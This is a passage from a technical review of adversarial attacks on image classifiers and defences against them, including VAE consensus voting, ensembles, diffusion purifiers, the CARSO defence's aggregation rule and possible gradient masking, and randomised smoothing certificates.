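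Däubener and Fischer's experiments support this. One CIFAR-10 network used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run. The attacker used 100 samples and a one-step attack. As the defender's samples rose from 1 to 100, accuracy on unattacked images rose from 92.7% to 93.7%, while accuracy under attack stayed at about 47%. For a network with random weights, tested on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack rose slightly, from 44.7% to 48.0%. They studied systems that average their outputs, and caution that the result does not apply directly to systems that count votes.

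Du and colleagues tested a system much closer to the consensus method. They purified each image 50 times and averaged the classifier's logits, which amounts to a mean-logit consensus with a different generator in place of the VAE. The table compares this with purifying each image once, on CIFAR-10. The energy-based purifier uses a network that scores how natural an image looks, and changes the image in 1,500 small, partly random steps guided by that score.

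| Purifier | Attack | One purified image | Average over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | None | 88.8% | 93.3% |
| Diffusion | BPDA, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 80.4% | 86.1% |
| Diffusion | Exact gradients, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| Diffusion | Exact gradients, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| Energy-based | Exact gradients, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 8.4% | 6.1% |

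Averaging helped by 5 to 8 points when there was no attack or a fairly weak one, but did slight harm under the strongest attacks. Averaging reinforces whichever label most of the purified versions get, and a strong attack makes that the wrong label for many images. A defender therefore can't make up for a successful attack by generating more neighbours.

Using only a few neighbours also helps an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. In the earlier example of ten neighbours with a 60% chance each of being right, the wrong label won 17% of the time. Over ten independent tries, it would win at least once with a probability of 84%. Using more neighbours or fixing the noise for each input would prevent this, but fixed noise also makes the system easier to attack with gradients if the attacker learns the noise.

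### VAE classifiers and agreement checks

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* tested thirteen defences that leading conferences had accepted. Almost all of their developers had tried adaptive attacks, but the paper still broke or seriously weakened all thirteen. One of them was a classifier built from a VAE. For each class, it encodes the image together with that class, draws ten codes, and decodes each code into an image and a label. It then combines four terms, including the reconstruction error and the error in the decoded label, into a score for the class.

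The developers' attacks had failed to reduce the defence's accuracy to zero on MNIST, even with a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square. The paper's researchers first tried random changes with many restarts, and after a few thousand tries accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%. Because of its own randomness, the classifier mislabelled even untouched digits 5% to 10% of the time, so enough tries were bound to produce an error.

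They then looked for changes that would work reliably. Of the four terms in the score, only the error in the decoded label differed much between classes, so they attacked that term alone. They also averaged over 100 codes instead of ten. Ordinary PGD then reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST (with a budget of 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (with a budget of 8/255). Sampling ten codes from a VAE and combining the results had given very little protection. The consensus method differs in using a separate classifier on the decoded images, but an attacker can average over its random codes in the same way.

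The VAE classifier also had a detector that rejected images with unusual class probabilities. The simplest way to evade it on CIFAR-10 was to imitate a real image of another class. The classifier worked on features computed by a separate pretrained network, and the attack changed the input until its features matched those of the other image. This fooled the classifier and the detector every time, because the features were almost those of a normal image and so anything computed from them looked normal.

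The same idea defeated a defence that resembles the agreement threshold in a vote. This defence adds random noise to the input many times and rejects the image if the classifier's logits shift too much. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. PGD tends to produce unusually confident mistakes, while attacks that seek the smallest change produce fragile ones, and both are easy to detect. The paper's attack instead matched the logits of an ordinary image from another class. That alone cut detection to 17%, and adding EOT cut it to zero. The developers had already tested EOT with standard PGD, and the attack's success rate stayed low, so averaging over noise is not enough if the attack has the wrong objective.

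For a VAE vote, the counterpart is the attack on the encoder that Willetts and colleagues describe.

### Ensembles and voting

"Ensemble everything everywhere" reports high accuracy under AutoAttack for a random ensemble. The defence makes several copies of the input at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and feeds them all to one network. It then combines predictions from several of the network's layers with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts the top score within each layer, then the top score for each class across layers, and takes the third-highest of the adjusted scores for each class. Like a vote, this stops one extreme prediction from deciding the result.

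*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found that the defence's loss surface was covered in spikes. The original attack passed Zimmermann and colleagues' test only 60% of the time. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues then built a stronger attack step by step. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

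| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy that takes a simple mean | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more samples, tuned steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a mean while computing the attack. When tested on the real system with CrossMax, most of the finished images still fooled it. An attacker can replace a majority vote over neighbours with a mean in the same way. Increasing the number of EOT samples to about 100 also made the attack much stronger, but further increases brought no consistent improvement.

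AutoAttack missed most of the adversarial examples that the tailored attack found. To support the defence, its developers had also shown that a large attack aimed at the class "cat" produced cat-like patterns, as often happens with robust networks. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the patterns in some cases but still found little robustness.

Their own first evaluation had a bug. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage limited its changes relative to the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total change could grow to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the mistake, and the figures above come from the corrected evaluation. The new attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the original defence.

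An ensemble can also vote across different networks. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, tested 14 digit classifiers, each trained on images shifted, flipped or rotated in a different way. The majority vote was 99.7% accurate on ordinary MNIST digits. To attack it, they computed a change for each network, mapped each change back to the original orientation and took a weighted sum. The vote's accuracy fell to 16.7% under a generous limit on the total change, 30% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm.

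A simpler attack targeted only one network, the classifier trained on digits shifted to the top left. The changes that fooled it also cut the vote's accuracy to 16.7%, although they were about twice as large. Even attacks on a network outside the ensemble reduced the vote's accuracy to 33.2%. Networks trained on differently transformed images evidently make many of the same mistakes. VAE neighbours all go through one classifier, so there is even more reason to expect them to share mistakes.

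Liao and colleagues also added classifiers trained on transformations that lose information, such as blurring and compression. The first 14 raised the vote's accuracy under attack by less than ten percentage points, and adding more raised it little or not at all. Ensembles of only these classifiers were about 50% accurate under PGD, regardless of size. The researchers conclude that any protection comes from the loss of information, and that the number of voters adds almost none. However, they could not send gradients back through these transformations, so a better attack might have reduced accuracy below 50%. A VAE also loses information, but an attacker can send gradients back through it.

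In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) attribute failures like these to *gradient consensus*, which means that the gradients through different random transformations point in similar directions, so one change to the image works against all of them. They measure it by the squared cosine of the angle between two gradients. Their defence puts four small filters in front of an unmodified classifier and trains the filters so that the gradients through them point in different directions. In their tests, it outperformed other purifiers and random defences, including under adaptive attacks.

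Disagreement makes an attack harder, but the protection is limited when there are few filters. Their theory covers a change built on one filter and used against the others, whereas an EOT attacker builds the change on all of them. If the gradients through four filters have equal length and are at right angles to each other, their average still has a cosine of 0.5 with each one. In Däubener and Fischer's linear formula, the attacker would then need a change about twice as large as one aimed perfectly at a single filter. This helps the defender but is far from immunity. A VAE vote does not get even this much by default, because nothing in its training makes the neighbours' gradients disagree.

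### Purifiers under exact gradients

Diffusion purifiers seemed stronger than most random defences for a while, partly because attacking them properly takes a lot of memory. A purifier may run hundreds of steps, and ordinary software stores the intermediate results of every step to compute gradients. Du and colleagues save only the image after each step, outside the graphics processor's memory, and recompute the rest when calculating gradients. This roughly doubles the running time but gives exact gradients and keeps the processor's memory use almost constant as the number of steps grows.

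The tests on CIFAR-10 used 510 images, 100 attack steps, 20 random samples per gradient and a budget of 8/255. DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, had a reported accuracy of 70.6% under an attack with approximate gradients, but this fell to 42.8% with exact gradients. The energy-based purifier fell from a reported 54.9% to 6.1%, although the new test used a version retrained with smoother internal functions. That version scored 49.8% under BPDA, so the retraining explains only a small part of the drop. On 100 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 4/255, DiffPure in front of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from a reported 40.9% to 22%.

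After finding an attack, they check it separately by saving the finished images and running each through the purifier 50 times. Some earlier tests stopped as soon as one random run produced a wrong label, which can count a lucky run as a successful attack. DiffAttack, an earlier attack on the same purifier, was reported to reduce accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues checked its images over 50 runs, accuracy was 61.6%. Poor checking can therefore make a defence look too weak, the opposite of the error that poor gradients can cause. When they repeated a test three times on the same 60 images, the standard deviation of accuracy was 5.4 points for single runs and 1.7 points for averages over 50 runs.

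A VAE defence doesn't have the memory problem. It encodes the image once and decodes each neighbour in one pass, which takes little computation for the defender but also makes it easy for an attacker to compute exact gradients.

### Attacks that search the latent space

An attacker can also turn a VAE against the defence. *Latent Transfer Attack* encodes an image with the VAE from Stable Diffusion and then changes the code $z$ instead of the pixels. It minimises

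$$-\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\ell\left(f(t(g(z))),\,y\right)\right] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max\left(0,\ |g(z)_i - x_i| - \epsilon\right)$$

The first term rewards decoded images that a classifier $f$ misclassifies after random resizing and cropping $t$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises pixel values that move by more than $\epsilon$ from the original, where $|x|$ is the number of pixel values. Every few steps, the method smooths the change to the code.

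The resulting changes are broad and follow the shapes in the picture, whereas ordinary attacks add fine, noise-like texture. A purifier that removes fine texture therefore has less to remove. The attack was computed on a standard ResNet-50 without knowledge of any defence, and it fooled a system using randomised smoothing 64.1% of the time, compared with 40.6% for the best of seven other attacks. Against DiffPure, the rates were 63.9% and 35.5%.

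The attacks with these success rates visibly alter the images. The nominal budget was 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet, and the penalty doesn't enforce it strictly. The reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255 per value, though the VAE's reconstruction error alone could account for much of that. In a study, eight participants took 19% of the attacked images for originals, compared with 91.5% of the untouched ones.

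The paper did not test a VAE purifier or a vote over VAE neighbours, but there is reason to expect both to be vulnerable. A decoder can produce the attacked image, so a similar VAE should reproduce it well, and the neighbours are likely to keep the attacker's change. An attacker with full knowledge could strengthen the attack by using the defender's own VAE and including the neighbours in the loss.

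### Realistic reconstructions

The best recent evidence in favour of VAE purification also comes from Räber and colleagues. They argue that realism makes a reconstruction hard to attack, where realism means how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural photographs. A realistic decoder adds plausible detail where the code contains none, such as leaves on a tree whose exact texture the encoder discarded. The added detail may cover up the attacker's change, and it keeps the image close to those the classifier was trained on.

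CRDR makes it possible to test this because one network can produce both plain and realistic reconstructions. The table shows accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet photographs attacked using PGD with exact gradients and perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Attack steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

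High realism more than doubled accuracy under the longest attack. This is partly because the classifier was more accurate on realistic images even without an attack. But the system also kept more of its clean accuracy with high realism, 31% after 400 steps compared with 17% with low realism.

Masked gradients do not seem to explain the difference. The loss surface was about equally rough in both settings, and accuracy fell to nearly zero at a budget of 16/255, as expected if the gradients work. Exact gradients were also more effective than both forms of BPDA at 4/255. The researchers also attacked the realistic setting with gradients from other realism settings, but this lowered its ten-step accuracy only from 35.9% to 34.5% on the full test set.

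The system still misclassified four in five photographs after 400 steps. The realistic setting had already considerably reduced its clean accuracy, since the same classifier scored 79% on Hyperprior's reconstructions. Ten-step results overstate the defence's robustness, because accuracy keeps falling after step 10, with most of the further loss occurring by step 50.

These results suggest that a consensus defence would do better with a decoder trained for realism than with a plain VAE, whose blurry images are closer to the low-realism setting. It is unknown whether voting over several realistic reconstructions would help further, because CRDR produces only one. Realism did not help classifiers that were already robust. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of eleven of the top models on RobustBench, and accuracy fell for all eleven.

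## How robust is CARSO, the most thoroughly tested VAE version?

CARSO combines a VAE with a classifier that is already robust. Räber and colleagues found that such a combination lowered accuracy, but CARSO's developers report large gains, even against an attacker who can compute gradients through the whole system. Ballarin, Ansuini and Bortolussi first described CARSO in *Carefully Blending Adversarial Training and Purification Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2023). *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final version in 2025 as *Blending adversarial training and representation-conditional purification via aggregation improves adversarial robustness*.

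If the reported accuracies are right, CARSO is one of the most robust image classifiers ever tested. However, its rule for combining the classifier's outputs may have stopped the attacks from working.

### From an input to a label

CARSO's classifier comes from *adversarial training*, which means training on attacked images with their correct labels. To label an image, the system takes six steps:

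1. Run the classifier on the input.
2. Record the activations, which are the intermediate values inside the network, from 26 layers.
3. Compress the activations into a summary of 512 numbers.
4. Draw eight random codes of 128 numbers each from the VAE's prior, a standard normal distribution.
5. Decode each code together with the summary, which gives eight reconstructions.
6. Run the same classifier on the eight reconstructions and combine its logits into one label.

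In the consensus method, the code describes the input, and the neighbours come from codes close to it. CARSO's codes are independent of the input and only add variation. All the information about the input is in the summary of the activations. CARSO discards the VAE's image encoder after training.

Ballarin and colleagues speculate that activations reveal more about an attack than the image does. A successful attack grows from a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the classifier's output, and the activations show how it grew. A VAE can therefore learn to map these activations to what the clean image probably looked like. But all eight reconstructions share one summary, so an attacker could spoil them all at once by changing it in the right way.

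CARSO uses a VAE partly to make the robustness test harder to pass, since an attacker can compute exact gradients through the VAE's decoder. The drawback is lower clean accuracy.

### Training on clean and attacked images

The classifier stays frozen while the VAE trains. Given the classifier's activations on an attacked training image, the VAE learns to reproduce the clean original. The attacks target only the classifier and are split equally among four settings: FGSM and 40-step PGD, each at half and full budget.

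Early trials on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST led to this mixture. When the VAE trained only on PGD images, clean accuracy was unsatisfactory, and the system remained vulnerable to FGSM and weaker attacks. Results were also worse when each batch contained only one kind of image, so every batch mixes clean images with images from all four kinds of attack.

Attacked images make up 50% of each training batch for CIFAR-10, 15% for CIFAR-100 and 1% for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Each TinyImageNet batch has 1,024 images, so about ten of them are attacked.

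### The reported accuracies

For the main tests, Ballarin and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for random defences, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. This version runs only AutoAttack's two forms of PGD, each for 100 steps, and averages each gradient over 20 random runs of the defence (EOT). Each run produces eight reconstructions, so every step uses 160 reconstructions. They tested the classifier alone with standard AutoAttack.

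| Images | Clean, classifier alone | Clean, CARSO | Attacked, classifier alone | Attacked, CARSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 86.86% | 67.73% | 76.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.85% | 68.06% | 39.18% | 66.65% |
| TinyImageNet | 65.19% | 56.32% | 31.30% | 53.56% |

CARSO loses between 5 and 9 points of clean accuracy and gains between 8 and 27 points under attack. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy is slightly higher than that of the most robust model in Bunzel's compilation (75.28%). Under a second attack on CIFAR-10, which used 200 steps of PGD with 20 runs per gradient, CARSO scored 76.89% and the best diffusion purifier in the comparison scored 66.41%.

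CARSO's 66.65% on CIFAR-100 is far above the usual range. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which describes a more recent purifier, reports 29.91% as the best result for purification under a 200-step attack with EOT. It also reports that an adversarially trained network of the same design as CARSO's classifier scored 35.65% under AutoAttack, little more than half of CARSO's score.

The attack lowers CARSO's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 1.4 points, compared with 34.7 points for the classifier alone. On TinyImageNet the drop is 2.8 points, compared with 33.9, and on CIFAR-10, the easiest of the three, it is 10.7 points. An attack normally lowers accuracy more when there are more classes to confuse, but here it lowers it less. Ballarin and colleagues also tried a weaker classifier on CIFAR-100, and the attack again lowered CARSO's accuracy by 1.4 points, from 57.23% to 55.80%. These small drops mean either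 that CARSO is exceptionally robust on these images or that the attack is failing.

### What the aggregation rule computes

Write $l_i^\alpha$ for the logit of class $i$ on reconstruction $\alpha$. CARSO gives class $i$ the probability

$$P_i = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{\alpha=1}^{8} e^{e^{l_i^\alpha}}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the same rule is

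$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{\alpha=1}^{8} e^{l_i^\alpha}$$

This is a *softmax*, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, but its scores are sums of exponentials instead of ordinary logits.

Ballarin and colleagues wanted a rule that an attacker could not overturn by changing the results for a few reconstructions. Under CARSO's rule, lowering a logit can at most remove that reconstruction's contribution to $S_i$, and the other seven still count. This fixes the weakness of averaging logits, where one extremely low logit can rule out a class.

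CARSO is much weaker against raised logits. Suppose there are two classes and eight reconstructions. On seven reconstructions, the correct class has a logit of 5 and the wrong class has 4. On the eighth, the correct class has 5 and the wrong class has 8. A majority vote, the mean probability and the mean logit would all pick the correct class. CARSO sums the exponentiated logits, which gives about 1,187 for the correct class and 3,363 for the wrong one, so it picks the wrong class because of a single reconstruction. Ballarin and colleagues argue that dividing by $Z$ limits the effect of raised logits, but $Z$ is the same for every class, so it cannot change which one wins.

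An attacker may not need to target a few specific reconstructions. The random codes are new on every run, so the natural attack is to change the summary that all the reconstructions share.

### How gradients could vanish

The rule can also produce extreme probabilities. Suppose one reconstruction gives the top two classes logits of 8 and 7. An ordinary softmax makes the first class 2.7 times as probable as the second. Under CARSO's rule, the difference between the scores is $e^8 - e^7 \approx 1{,}884$, so the first class becomes $e^{1884}$ times as probable, and a computer stores the second class's probability as exactly zero.

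This matters because one of AutoAttack's two losses for random defences is the *cross-entropy*, $-\ln P_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Its derivative with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln P_y)}{\partial S_i} = P_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y]$$

If the computer stores $P_y$ as 1 and all the other probabilities as 0, these derivatives are all zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, and averaging the derivatives over more random runs still gives zero.

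Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost all of the defence's gradient entries were zero, and PGD barely worked. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, made the attack much more effective.

With many classes, the gradient can vanish even when CARSO's logits are moderate. In single-precision arithmetic, which neural networks commonly use, $e^{-x}$ becomes exactly zero when $x$ is above about 104. Suppose all eight reconstructions give the top class a probability of one half under an ordinary softmax, and every other class has a logit of 0. With ten classes, the top class then has $e^{l} = 9$, and the difference between the scores is $8 \times (9 - 1) = 64$, which leaves a tiny but usable gradient. With 100 classes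 the difference is 784, and with 200 classes it is 1,584. The gradient would therefore vanish on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet but could survive on some CIFAR-10 images, which matches the pattern in the reported accuracies.

The match is suggestive, but the calculation depends on assumed logits. Unlike an ordinary softmax, CARSO's rule gives different probabilities when all logits rise or fall by the same amount. Logits of −2 and −3, for example, would give scores only 0.09 apart on one reconstruction. Finding out how often the gradients vanish would require measuring the real models' logits.

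AutoAttack's second loss should be less affected. Croce and Hein designed the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR) to prevent this kind of failure:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} u_j - u_y}{u_{(1)} - u_{(3)}}$$

Here $u_j$ is the score of class $j$, and $u_{(1)}$ and $u_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change DLR. Across 43 models, the automatic version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with DLR.

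If the attack on CARSO used the scores $S_i$ or the logarithms of the probabilities, DLR should still have a gradient, although exponentiating the logits pushes the loss towards its minimum of −1, where it is flatter. For one reconstruction with logits of 8, 5 and 2, DLR is −0.5 on the logits and −0.95 on their exponentials. PGD can still work on a flat loss because it uses only the signs of the gradient in an $\ell_\infty$ attack. But if the attack used the probabilities $P_i$, and the computer stored them as 1, 0 and 0, DLR would stay at −1 and have no gradient either.

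### The same system with other rules

Ballarin and colleagues also tested CARSO with three other ways of combining the outputs.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit | 86.88% | 0.86% | 68.08% | 4.36% |
| Mean probability | 86.88% | 0.92% | 68.07% | 4.39% |
| CARSO's rule | 86.86% | 76.13% | 68.06% | 66.65% |
| Majority vote | 86.91% | 86.02% | 68.05% | 66.98% |

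They dismiss the majority-vote result because more than 99% of the gradients were zero or not valid numbers. They read the other results as strong support for their rule and as proof that it is central to the system's robustness.

The table also supports a less favourable explanation, that the whole reported gain comes from the last step, where CARSO combines the classifier's outputs. When that step takes mean logits or mean probabilities instead, CARSO does far worse than its classifier alone, so the VAE evidently gives attackers an easy way to change the label.

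On CIFAR-100, the attack on CARSO's own rule left 66.65% accuracy, barely less than the 66.98% left by the attack on the majority vote, which had almost no usable gradients. On CIFAR-10 the gap is about ten points, so the gradients of CARSO's rule must have helped the attack there.

CARSO's rule is also closer to the mean probability than it looks. Let $p_i^\alpha$ be the ordinary softmax probability of class $i$ on reconstruction $\alpha$, and let $Q^\alpha = \sum_j e^{l_j^\alpha}$ be the number by which that softmax divides. Then

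$$S_i = \sum_{\alpha=1}^{8} Q^\alpha\, p_i^\alpha$$

The class with the highest $S_i$ wins. CARSO therefore chooses its label by averaging the ordinary probabilities, giving more weight to reconstructions with a larger $Q^\alpha$. If $Q^\alpha$ were the same for all eight reconstructions, CARSO and the mean-probability version would give the same label to every image. They would then have the same adversarial examples, and any difference in measured accuracy would come from the attack.

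If the CIFAR-10 figures reflect real robustness, then for about three quarters of the test images, some permitted change would fool the unweighted average but none would fool the weighted one. The weights can't help when the classifier gives all eight reconstructions the same wrong label, because all four rules then return that label. The four rules' accuracies on unattacked images differ by at most 0.05 points, which suggests that the classifier nearly always gives all eight reconstructions of such an image the same label. It may do so less often under attack, but an attacker who knows the system can aim for the same wrong label on all eight.

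A simple way to test this would be to take the images that fooled the mean-probability version and give them to CARSO with its real rule. Zhang and colleagues used this method to show that the CrossMax rule in "Ensemble everything everywhere" was masking gradients. Images made against a plain mean fooled the real system more often than images made by attacking it directly. Ballarin and colleagues do not report such a test.

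A tester could also attack CARSO with $\ln S_i$ as the score for each class. The logarithm doesn't change the order of the classes, so the system would return the same labels as before, which it might not with CrossMax or the mean because they are different rules. The softmax of the new scores is $S_i / \sum_j S_j$, which avoids the second exponential and its extreme probabilities. If accuracy fell under the new attack, the old gradients would explain why it had been higher before.

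### The developers' own checks

Ballarin and colleagues checked for gradient masking. They point out that every step of CARSO is differentiable, so an attacker needs no approximation. AutoAttack's built-in diagnostics also found no problem with CARSO's own rule. The same diagnostics flagged the majority vote, so they would probably have detected the problem if nearly all of CARSO's gradients had been exactly zero. This is the paper's best evidence against complete vanishing, but it is weaker evidence against non-zero gradients that point in poor directions.

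A differentiable system can still mask its gradients. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of a frozen classifier and trained it on attacked images for at most one pass through the data, at a very low learning rate. The network had no steps that normally destroy gradients, and it had a shortcut connection, which usually helps gradients flow. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few percent, but an attack that worked around the masking succeeded nearly every time.

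Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such systems and picked one at random for each prediction. With adversarially trained classifiers, this combination scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack. The version of AutoAttack for random defences uses only gradients, so it has no other method to fall back on when the gradients are misleading. Attacks without gradients partly worked on the single systems but failed against the random combination. Adding a gradient-free attack to the tests of CARSO would therefore not be enough to establish how robust CARSO is.

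Like these systems, CARSO has a learned front end, a frozen classifier and random outputs. But their front ends were trained directly on the classifier's loss, while CARSO's was trained to reconstruct images, so CARSO may not have the same masking.

In the other check, Ballarin and colleagues repeated the attack with a budget of 0.95. Accuracy fell below 4.7% on CIFAR-10, below 1% on CIFAR-100 and to about zero on TinyImageNet. They take this as a sign that gradient masking has little effect, because guessing would have been more accurate.

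This is a weak test because a budget of 0.5 already reduces any system to guessing, and with 0.95 an attacker can replace almost any picture with almost any other. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) holds that an attack with no limit should bring accuracy to exactly zero. In its own tests, one attack left 16% accuracy even though it could change every pixel completely, which the paper attributes to gradient masking under cross-entropy. CARSO's accuracy falls much closer to zero, but the CIFAR-10 figure may still mean that some of the attack's searches failed.

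A budget of 0.95 is also about 30 times the one used in the main tests. Within it, a random starting point or a single large step can turn a photograph into something like static, and the classifier is probably much less confident on such images. So the gradient could be useful to the attack there but vanish close to the original photograph. Testing budgets between the two, such as 16/255 and 32/255, would be more informative, since accuracy should fall steadily as the budget grows if the attack works.

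The second attack on CIFAR-10, with 200 steps, adds little evidence on this point because it used only cross-entropy, the loss that CARSO's rule is most likely to disrupt.

### CARSO without a robust classifier

In another experiment, Ballarin and colleagues replaced the adversarially trained classifier with an ordinary one. CARSO uses its classifier twice, first to supply the activations and then to label the reconstructions, and they tested the replacement separately for each use.

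| Supplies the activations | Labels the reconstructions | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 73.14% | 70.70% | 43.95% | 40.32% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 88.92% | 79.75% | 68.76% | 67.16% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 86.86% | 76.13% | 68.06% | 66.65% |

A white-box attack of this strength usually leaves an ordinary classifier with almost no accuracy. But with ordinary classifiers in both places, the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 2.4 points, to 70.70%. The system seems to keep 97% of its clean accuracy, compared with 88% for the full version of CARSO. Its accuracy under attack is also far above the roughly 42% that Du and colleagues measured for diffusion purifiers under exact gradients.

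It would be surprising if a small VAE made two fragile classifiers this robust. Vanishing gradients would explain the result more easily, since ordinary training tends to produce more confident classifiers, whose larger logits make CARSO's rule more extreme. This also fits the second row, where an ordinary classifier supplies the activations and robust accuracy is higher than in the full system on both datasets.

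Ballarin and colleagues kept the adversarially trained classifier in both places because this worked better on TinyImageNet, where accuracy under attack was 53.56% rather than 52.81%. They note that measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound. They also call for a thorough investigation of how the aggregation rule makes the system so much more robust.

### No independent test so far

No one appears to have published an independent re-evaluation of CARSO. RobustBench welcomes outside tests with adaptive attacks and aims to show the best known robust accuracy for each model, but its leaderboard excludes classifiers that use randomness, such as CARSO.

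A defence published in a journal still needs such a test. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, reports breaking more than 30 published defences, and describes one that a leading security conference accepted in 2024. The paper presenting that defence reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST with a budget of 0.5, which is mathematically impossible. Changing one line of the evaluation code reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. None of CARSO's figures are impossible in this way, and its developers tested it more carefully than most.

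Ballarin and colleagues have released CARSO's code and pre-trained models, so others can run the missing tests. If the images that fool the mean-probability version also fool the real one, CARSO's accuracy on CIFAR-10 could fall from 76% to almost zero. If they don't, a tester would still need to try the attack on $\ln S_i$ before accepting the reported figures.

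## Can the vote come with a proof?

Attacks can't prove that a defence holds, so CARSO's accuracy is still in doubt. A *certificate* proves that no change smaller than a stated size can alter the label of a given image. A vote over VAE neighbours can have a certificate, but with an ordinary encoder the certificate probably covers only tiny changes to the pixels.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. Cao and Gong's vote over random points in a cube works in much the same way but has no proof of robustness. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how large a change such a vote can withstand when the noise is Gaussian.

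Let $h$ be any function that takes an image and returns a label. The smoothed classifier $H$ returns the label that $h$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

$$H(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\left[h(x+\varepsilon) = c\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ shifts every pixel value independently, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose that $h$ gives a noisy copy the label $A$ with probability at least $p_A$, and any other particular label with probability at most $p_B$, where $p_A$ is larger than $p_B$. Then $H$ returns $A$ for every image $x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where

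$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal value falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, because 90% of standard normal values fall below 1.28. The radius $R$ grows with the noise and the lead of the top label.

With two classes, the proof looks for the worst possible $h$. Among all functions that label a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies $A$, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to the change $\delta$. With this boundary, the change lowers $A$'s share to

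$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, a change of length 0.3 lowers the share to 75%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Since $h$ might have such a boundary, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

The theorem assumes nothing else about $h$, so $h$ can be a network of any size or a chain of several networks, and its output may be random. A VAE can therefore be part of $h$.

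### Counting enough votes

For a neural network, the vote shares have no exact formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They classify 100 noisy copies to guess the leading label, then classify 100,000 new ones and count the votes for that label. The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard statistical method, turns the count into a lower bound on $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. They use $1 - p_A$ for $p_B$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If the lower bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

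The number of votes limits the radius even when they are unanimous. If all $n$ copies receive the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/n}$, which gives the following largest radii:

| Votes, all for one label | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 10 | $0.003\,\sigma$ |
| 100 | $1.50\,\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | $2.46\,\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | $3.20\,\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | $3.81\,\sigma$ |

Ten neighbours, the number in Akbarian and colleagues' vote, therefore prove almost nothing even if they all agree.

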